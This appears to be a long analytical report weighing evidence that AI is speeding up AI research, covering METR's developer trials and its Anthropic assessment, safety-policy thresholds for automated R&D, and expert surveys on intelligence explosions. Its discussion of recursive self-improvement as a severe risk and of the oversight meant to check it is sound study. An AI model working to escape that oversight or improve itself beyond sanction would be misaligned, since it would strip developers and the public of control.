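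Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only what came before, and had it suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

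The researcher had chosen badly in these cases, so was easier to beat than usual. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview also won at that rate, it would beat researchers overall only if they chose badly more than about two thirds of the time. Although Claude was the judge, the test is decent evidence that newer models have better judgement than older ones, but it doesn't show that they have better judgement than the researchers.

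### Whether AI makes people faster

The best-known test of uplift is a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

The developers thought that AI was speeding them up (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*), but it was slowing them down. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys in which AI company staff estimate their own uplift, although the developers were using tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than today's.

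METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the original developers an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These estimates correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both intervals include no effect.

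METR thinks the real effect was probably larger, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that benefited most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

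Holding back even one such task can greatly lower the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take ten hours each without AI and nine hours with it, plus one that takes twenty hours without AI and two with it. AI saves about 25% of the total time. If the developer holds back the last task, the measured saving is only 10%. The first trial may have had the same problem on a smaller scale. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

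Some developers also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so the time they recorded for a task became a poor measure of how long it took them. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, adjusted for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favor a high estimate. That is far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026. The staff used a newer model and did different work, so both figures could be right, but the trial is not evidence for the larger one.

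METR no longer considers this design reliable and is looking at alternatives. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks. But even fewer developers might agree to take part if they could be assigned to work without AI. METR could also set the tasks itself, as many earlier experiments did, but then the results would apply less to the work developers choose to do.

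### OpenAI's real research tasks

Records of everyday work avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to give up AI or pick tasks for a trial. Naam bases much of his scepticism on OpenAI's chart of how often its agents succeed at tasks from its researchers. He sees little progress in the first seven months of 2026, because July's 80% horizon of roughly 15 minutes was about the same as the average for the whole period.

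OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which contains the chart, reports that success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. Naam and OpenAI may be measuring different things, because Naam counts only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. If OpenAI's success rates include tasks where someone stepped in, they could have risen while unaided success stayed the same.

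Comparing July with the average of the whole period is also a weak test of progress, because OpenAI's use of agents grew rapidly during the year. Suppose the number of tasks doubled every month, and the success rate rose by two percentage points a month, from 74% in January to 86% in July. About half of all tasks would then date from July, so the average for the whole period would be about 84%, only two points below July's rate, even though the rate had risen by 12 points since January.

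OpenAI's researchers also gave agents more complex work as the year went on, which could hide progress if the tasks became harder in ways that their estimated length didn't capture. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The chart is therefore weak evidence that progress has stalled, but better evidence that agents still depend on people, which OpenAI and Naam agree on. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

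## Measurements inside AI companies

Measuring how fast a company's models are improving requires the scores of every model it has built, including unreleased ones, and figures on the chips and people behind them; records of single tasks can't show it. Outsiders almost never see these scores and figures, but METR did in the autumn of 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds that the pace of progress at Anthropic has very roughly doubled.

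METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores, figures on training compute and headcount, records of code written and money spent on running AI agents, and data on gains in training efficiency. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

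In findings published on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project shared this view. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

### Two slopes on one index

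The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's record on the AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic's models gained about as much on benchmarks as they had in the previous two.

Unreleased models make a big difference to this comparison. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate. The unreleased models make a lasting change in the rate more plausible. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno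 a la IA* (2026), they also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic gave in its technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5.

The published interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. The result also depends on how far apart the index places easy and hard tasks. Suppose a company's scores rise by 20 points in two years and then by another 20 in one year. Progress appears to have doubled, but if the last 20 points represent only as much improvement as 12 of the earlier ones, it has sped up by a factor of 1.2. Brinsa reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

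Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* is more reassuring. It reports that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and that almost every version gave an estimate of around two. Both accounts can be right if most of the estimates are close together and a few are much lower. But at 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain, so the conclusion depends heavily on which assumptions are reasonable.

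The strongest criticism that Rodriguez found came from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came out of a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. Ord calculates that without this gain, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Suppose, for example, that scores used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 20. If the larger run accounts for six of the 20 points, the other 14 give a speed-up of 1.4.

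The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of the evidence that Anthropic hadn't redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a good answer to the objection that METR relied on one graph, but it can't persuade someone who doubts METR's judgement, because they can't see the redacted evidence.

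METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. As possible explanations, it suggests that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or that its models are less tuned to the benchmarks than theirs. The first explanation matters for long-range scenarios because a company that is catching up can double its pace without any change in the pace of the best available AI. It would also mean that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 was unusually slow, so a return to normal would look like an acceleration. METR lists a slow baseline among the reasons it might have overestimated the speed-up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

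Because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, it could also show a doubling while progress on messier work barely changed, and METR is less certain about progress on that work. The index can also understate progress. Rodriguez notes that mathematics scores have not begun rising much faster, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A benchmark of questions with known answers may miss that kind of improvement altogether.

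### Crediting the speed-up to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute use was already growing steadily during the earlier trend and has kept growing, so it could explain the acceleration only if that growth had sped up. METR had the company's own compute figures to check for this. This conclusion is better supported than the rest of the attribution because it depends more on records than on people's impressions.

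Hiring, better data and new research ideas remain possible explanations even if compute is ruled out. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 but that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026. According to Rodriguez, a burst of hiring or a breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted so long. The timing also fits AI as the cause, since the change came around when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours.

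One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to setup, but that they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because other things were also changing. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI progress and found that progress had sped up on three of them, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The best fit had separate trends for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. A new way of training models can therefore greatly speed up progress even if people do all the research.

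Anthropic already had reasoning models before October 2025, so these models can't easily explain a change that began only then. But METR's baseline includes months from before and after reasoning models arrived. If the faster trend began partway through the baseline period, some of the later acceleration could be a continuation of that trend.

"About 80%" is also easy to misread. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. With METR's low figure of 1.3 for the total speed-up, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2, and with its high figure of 3, it would be about 2.1.

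Even perfect data might not produce a single percentage for AI's share of progress. Suppose a laboratory doubles its staff while AI doubles what each person gets done. Output rises from one unit to four. Without AI, it would have risen only to two, so AI seems responsible for two of the three extra units. The same reasoning credits hiring with two of the three, so the shares add up to 133%. Anthropic could get a cleaner answer by restricting AI use in randomly chosen teams for a few months, but would lose some of the progress it wanted to measure.

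METR found that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Staff did describe early signs of more autonomous work in several parts of training. If METR is right, the pace of research can roughly double while AI's capacity to improve itself remains low.

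### Twelvefold people and twofold progress

In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic employees said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, but even if the answers were accurate, they would be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace.

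Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute, and AI research speeds up only the first. If the two used to contribute equally, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.
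2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two are equally important and can partly replace each other, research speeds up only by the square root of the increase in labour. Cotra allows for a software speed-up of two to three times, which takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need a still larger boost just to keep it up.

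Cotra estimates that the required uplift is about tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less. She means researchers who do everything ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

Her second step assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and experimental compute is 1, but the historical data on this are inconclusive. The table shows how much the assumption matters if software and training compute contributed equally in the past. All the figures are somewhat too high because the table leaves out the third step.

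| True uplift in researchers' labour | Overall pace if σ is 1 | Overall pace if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.2 times the old pace | 1.2 times |
| 4-fold | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 12-fold | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Unlimited | No limit | 1.5 times |

An uplift of 12 is compatible with a doubled pace, but also with a much smaller speed-up. As the last row shows, if σ were 0.5, even infinitely fast researchers could raise the pace by only half. METR's central estimate implies that AI has already raised it by more than that. If that estimate is right and the speed-up is correctly attributed to AI, scarce compute has held researchers back less severely than some of the historical data suggested. A true speed-up of 1.3, however, would fit either column.

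### How far to trust self-reports

Estimates by Anthropic's staff have risen quickly. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the 132 engineers the company surveyed in August 2025 could hand over up to 20% of their work completely. According to a comment that wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong, one of Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, gave a median uplift of twofold and a mean of more than threefold for heavy users. The fourfold estimate came in March 2026 and the twelvefold estimate in October 2026. The upward trend is more believable than the numbers themselves, because people probably notice real improvement when they move to a better model.

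METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers to find out what such numbers mean, asking separately about the speed and value of their work. The median reported increase in speed was threefold, but the median reported increase in value was only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the question. The gap makes sense because people use AI for many things they would not otherwise have done. An engineer who builds three charts in the time one used to take is three times as fast, but the second and third charts may be worth little.

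The workers estimated in retrospect that AI had increased the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, and they expected a 2.5-fold increase by March 2027. Their answers were fairly consistent, and METR discarded only 3% of respondents for odd answers. But everyone could still be overestimating by the same amount, as the developers in METR's first trial did. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than other groups, perhaps because they knew about that trial.

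Counting code avoids relying on memory but creates other problems. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under several standard economic models this implies that coding agents alone have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. In one such model, coding used to be half of research and can partly substitute for the rest, so eight times as much code multiplies research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

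Suppose coding could not replace any other work, and each project needed a fixed amount of it. If coding took up half of a researcher's time, making it infinitely fast could then only double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that either coding does replace some other work, for instance when people test an idea instead of thinking it through, or much of the new code is less useful than the old.

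Kwa rules out the second possibility by assuming that each line is as good and concise as before. This assumption is the weakest part of his argument, because AI can produce long-winded code and makes low-value projects easy enough to try. One reader replied that his team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

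### Evidence the public can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's report that was not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and which of its conclusions depended on that material. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

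Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. That is a plausible reason to withhold a training method, but a less convincing one to withhold totals such as the share of the research budget spent on running AI, which Cunningham and colleagues asked companies to release. McCandlish promised that the company would publish a separate report on the pace of progress within weeks.

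There are still some reasons to trust METR. Donations fund it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions. It also reached a less comfortable result than the one Anthropic published in August. But it can do this kind of work only when companies give it access, and it saw data that Anthropic's researchers had collected and explained.

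The redactions most weaken METR's assessment of future progress. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and saw no sign of any that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Zvi regrets that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, which would help show whether progress will continue to accelerate. The benchmark comparison leaves that question open, because two straight lines with different slopes show only that the pace changed once, while self-sustaining acceleration would require the line to keep bending upward. METR saw hints that some growth rates had risen again recently, and several forecasters brought their dates for superintelligence forward after reading the report.

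### A threshold at twofold

Whether the figure is above or below two matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling the risks of more capable models, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

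In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

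METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed it by October. That seems likely but doesn't quite follow, because METR compared the past year with the average rate since March 2024, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's fastest earlier stretch was 20% faster than its average, twice the average is only about 1.7 times the fastest rate.

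Nobody can measure progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03, so a sharp threshold leaves the company considerable discretion. In early November, Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that in a later filing the company said it had met the threshold, judging by both the current pace and what it expected from its next models. Companies have legal reasons to avoid false statements in such filings, so this is better evidence than a blog post. But they also have reasons to list every conceivable risk, and investors may like to hear that a company is moving fast.

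METR had found Anthropic's earlier evidence much weaker. In May 2026 it reviewed the February risk report in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought had too few participants, overly coarse answer options and a framing that made the results hard to interpret. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

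### Counting the work AI leads

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which sorts its AI research by how much of the work Claude does. The share that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

A jump of this size can result from a much smaller change in what Claude does. If "leading" means doing more than half of a task, and Claude's share of a typical task rises from 45% to 55%, many tasks would move into the "leading" category at once, even though people had handed over only another tenth of the work. The index can show that Claude's role is growing, but it doesn't show that self-improvement capacity grew 26-fold in six months.

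OpenAI uses a milestone instead. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A system that often needs help can still meet the intern milestone, so the announcement is consistent with OpenAI's records of frequent human intervention. The milestone describes the hardest work that AI can do, while Anthropic's 26% measures how much work AI leads, so the two can't be compared, and neither measures the pace of progress.

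Anthropic has since begun to limit how soon it uses new models in research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes an essay of 30 November in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day waiting period. During this time, Anthropic won't use a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. The direct effect on pace should be small, since researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the new model's advantage over it.

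Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and that outsiders can't check whether it keeps to the rule. Resident evaluators could check this if they had the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators this access, but Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have so far received less, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

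## What experts say when surveyed

AI has not yet taken over all AI research at any company, so nobody can measure what happens after that. Surveys can still show what informed people expect and how widely they disagree. The main surveys all predate METR's November 2026 findings on Anthropic, so most respondents could not have known that progress at a leading company had probably doubled.

### An even chance of an explosion

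Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at top AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 of them. A random group of about 300 assessed the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that in less than five years this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast. The median researcher in this group gave the argument about an even chance (41% to 60%) of being broadly correct, the same as in 2016 and 2022.

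Other questions were about the years after *high-level machine intelligence*, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Outcome | Median probability, 2023 | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress is dramatically faster within 2 years | 20% | 298 |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 297 |
| AI is vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 281 |
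| The same within 30 years | 60% | 282 |

The 20% estimate is compatible with the even chance, because it covers two years rather than five and the argument is only that progress *could* become ten times as fast. The median researcher seems to expect a dramatic acceleration eventually, but not straight away.

These questions are about technology in general, so someone who expects AI to improve explosively while medicine and energy change slowly should give a low answer. The two-year period also starts late, only once machines are better than people at everything, including wiring a house, which the researchers thought had an even chance of being feasible in 17 years. AI could have taken over AI research long before then, and much of the acceleration might already have happened.

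The researchers' answers to another question fit poorly with the even chance of an explosion. They estimated how much less AI progress there would have been over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. They thought cheaper computing had mattered most, and researchers' effort and better algorithms least. If they are right, AI that mainly supplies effort and algorithms might speed up progress less than the explosion argument assumes. However, so many answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

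Between 2016 and 2023, AI researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner, but they did not become more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. In 2016, their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. By 2023, that date was 2047. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives 2042 for the latest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, with 1,580 researchers in the analysis. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, which breaks an earlier pattern. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the report of an earlier expert survey, noted that predictions tended to fall about 25 years ahead regardless of when they were made.

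### A tripled pace before 2029

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey about the pace of AI progress. METR ran it with the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and tracks their predictions. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten *superforecasters*, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site.

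The surveyed experts estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, *effective compute* would grow by as large a factor as it did from 2018 through 2023. Effective compute combines hardware and algorithms, so doubling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency quadruples it. Fitting six years of growth into two means tripling the pace, and growth compounds. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

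The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought improvements made after a model's main training were the most likely to speed up, and that growth in physical computing power probably wouldn't.

METR then asked participants how their forecasts would change if AI outdid human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, to 20.5%. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. The medians do converge, but only at about one in five, so both groups thought AI could be very capable at research and still probably not triple the pace in time. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts would consider a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

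The pilot surveyed only eight experts, so the median lies between the fourth and fifth answers, and one person changing their mind can move it. On several questions, the answers differed by orders of magnitude, and some participants seem to have understood the terms differently. The pilot is more useful for identifying what experts disagree about than for estimating the probability of a scenario.

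### Company researchers, academics and forecasters

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025: seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics and five others. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that all but two said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion.

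The paper's own wording is weaker. Of the 25 experts, 23 were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an explosion as if it were the natural consequence of automation, and the other two disliked the term. People can speculate about an event without thinking it likely, so the 23 shouldn't be counted as predicting an explosion. A clearer result is that 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

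Most of the experts expected AI to go from helping with code to doing research by itself. They disagreed about what would come next, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers have seen more of the evidence, but they also chose to work at firms whose plans depend on rapid progress. More data might not settle the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues), a report on an expert workshop in July 2025, describes the same split over what everyone can already see. Some observers take AI companies' use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, and others regard it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

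Trained forecasters were more cautious than the experts in the pilot, but less cautious on one question in the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, company staff, policy specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's predictions, made in April and May 2026, of when an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time on METR's measure. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

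One likely reason is that "expert" means something different in each survey. The pilot's eight experts all had some experience forecasting AI trends, while the panel's experts include many people who study the economy or government policy. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies do.

Experts and superforecasters in the pilot disagreed most about AI's effects on society. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that the pace of AI progress had increased tenfold. The experts generally took a tripling of that pace to mean that AI had reached human level in all areas. Superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical limits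 and human intervention to prevent the most extreme outcomes. So even if the two groups agreed on how fast AI would progress, most of their disagreement about how much it would change society would remain.

### How wording changes the answers

Grace and colleagues asked about dates in two ways. Half of the researchers named the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen by a given year. Researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving within 17 years under the first wording and within 34 years under the second. The published date of 2047 combines the answers to both.

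The gap was even larger between questions about tasks and questions about occupations. Respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. In the 2024 round, the dates were 2042 and 2098. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues can't explain the difference, though thinking about particular jobs first may have made full automation seem further away.

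A survey percentage may also measure something other than probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had to be corrected because it presented 23% as the experts' estimate of how likely a "rapid progress" scenario was. The figure was their prediction of the share of panelists who would say progress had been rapid. A person who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, could reasonably have answered 20%.

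The panel's forecast of AGI is also indirect. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert thought such agreement 80% likely and, if it happened, expected it in 2050.

AI research is one of those occupations, but the date doesn't show when the experts expect AI to take it over. One person might expect that to happen in 2035, with other office work following fifteen years later because companies and machines adapt slowly. Another might expect AI research to be among the last jobs automated, in which case self-improvement couldn't have sped up the rest. Both would answer 2050, though they imagine very different futures. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last automated,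 the most common category was computing or mathematical work, with 91 answers. Forecasters who use explicit models, such as the AI Futures Project, at least state which mechanism they assume.

The term "recursive self-improvement" causes similar trouble. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. It gives the following answers on when recursive self-improvement will exist:

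| Answer | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| It already exists | 26.2% |
| Within two years | 21.4% |
| In 3 to 25 years | 35% |
| Never | 2.9% |

The term meant that a system helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with less human intervention. Respondents had to decide for themselves how much less was enough, so the 26.2% may include many people who agree with the other respondents about what AI can do.

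### Who answers, and what they have seen

AI Impacts got answers from 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this is normal for such a large survey and has probably not distorted the results much. The invitation didn't mention risk, respondents were paid, and almost everyone who started the survey finished it. People who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad, as everyone else. This is good evidence that the extinction figure isn't the result of worried researchers being keener to respond. It is weaker evidence that the answers to the intelligence explosion question are undistorted, because enthusiasts might be as keen to respond as worried researchers.

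Self-selection is a bigger problem in the interviews. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found seven through papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They looked for critics as well as believers, but critics who think the idea is silly are unlikely to have written a paper about it or to agree to discuss it for an hour.

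Few respondents in any of these surveys have seen the records that METR used at Anthropic. Portfolio notes that company researchers are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts survey because their employers publish less than they used to. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel started with 76 industry experts, 20 of whom worked for one of five leading AI companies. Company staff can be wrong too, as their widely varying estimates of uplift suggest, but outsiders may be judging models that are months out of date. That gap could grow if companies keep the models best able to speed up AI research for themselves, as half of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected. Only a fifth expected a public release.

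### The record so far

Some forecasts from the Institute's panel can now be checked. In November and December 2025, the Institute asked the panel to forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, as an indicator of AI's ability to contribute to AI research. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

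That test had only 15 problems, so the difference between 14% and 33% is about three problems. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that earlier models had already collectively solved three of the problems, and GPT-5.2 added only two more. But in September 2025 the Institute had reported that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

When the spring 2026 survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, already close to the year-end forecast.

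The experts' later date implies that they expected progress to slow sharply. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 2026 means doubling about every seven months, while reaching eight hours in 2030 from there means doubling only about every three years. Some experts may have expected this, but they may also have answered the two questions separately and never compared them. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would go from Mythos Preview's level to eight hours in under six months.

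People who follow AI closely may do better. In a survey about 2025, about half of which covered AI research benchmarks, forecasters expected AI to close most of the gap to the best human score on RE-Bench that year. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports that by May, OpenAI's o4-mini had already passed the median human expert, though not necessarily the best one, on the five tasks METR tested. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the respondents were mostly junior people who expected powerful AI fairly soon, so their forecasts would have looked good in any year of rapid progress, whether or not they understood its causes.

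This record is a reason to move experts' dates for benchmark milestones earlier. It is much weaker evidence about the even chance of an explosion or the 20% chance of a tripled pace, because someone could underestimate benchmark scores and still be right that better models speed up research only a little. No forecast of an explosion has reached its deadline yet, and the pilot's question about a tripled pace stays open until the end of 2028 unless the pace triples sooner.

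## Simulation models that turn the evidence into dates

A growth equation gives the conditions under which AI progress would speed up, but not the date. To estimate dates, a modeller enters today's values for chips, software and AI's share of research into a simulation, which moves forward in small time steps. At each step it calculates how capable AI is, how much of the research AI can do at that level, how much faster research goes as a result, and how much better AI will be at the next step. The simulation thus calculates the year in which AI replaces the last human researcher, rather than taking it as an input.

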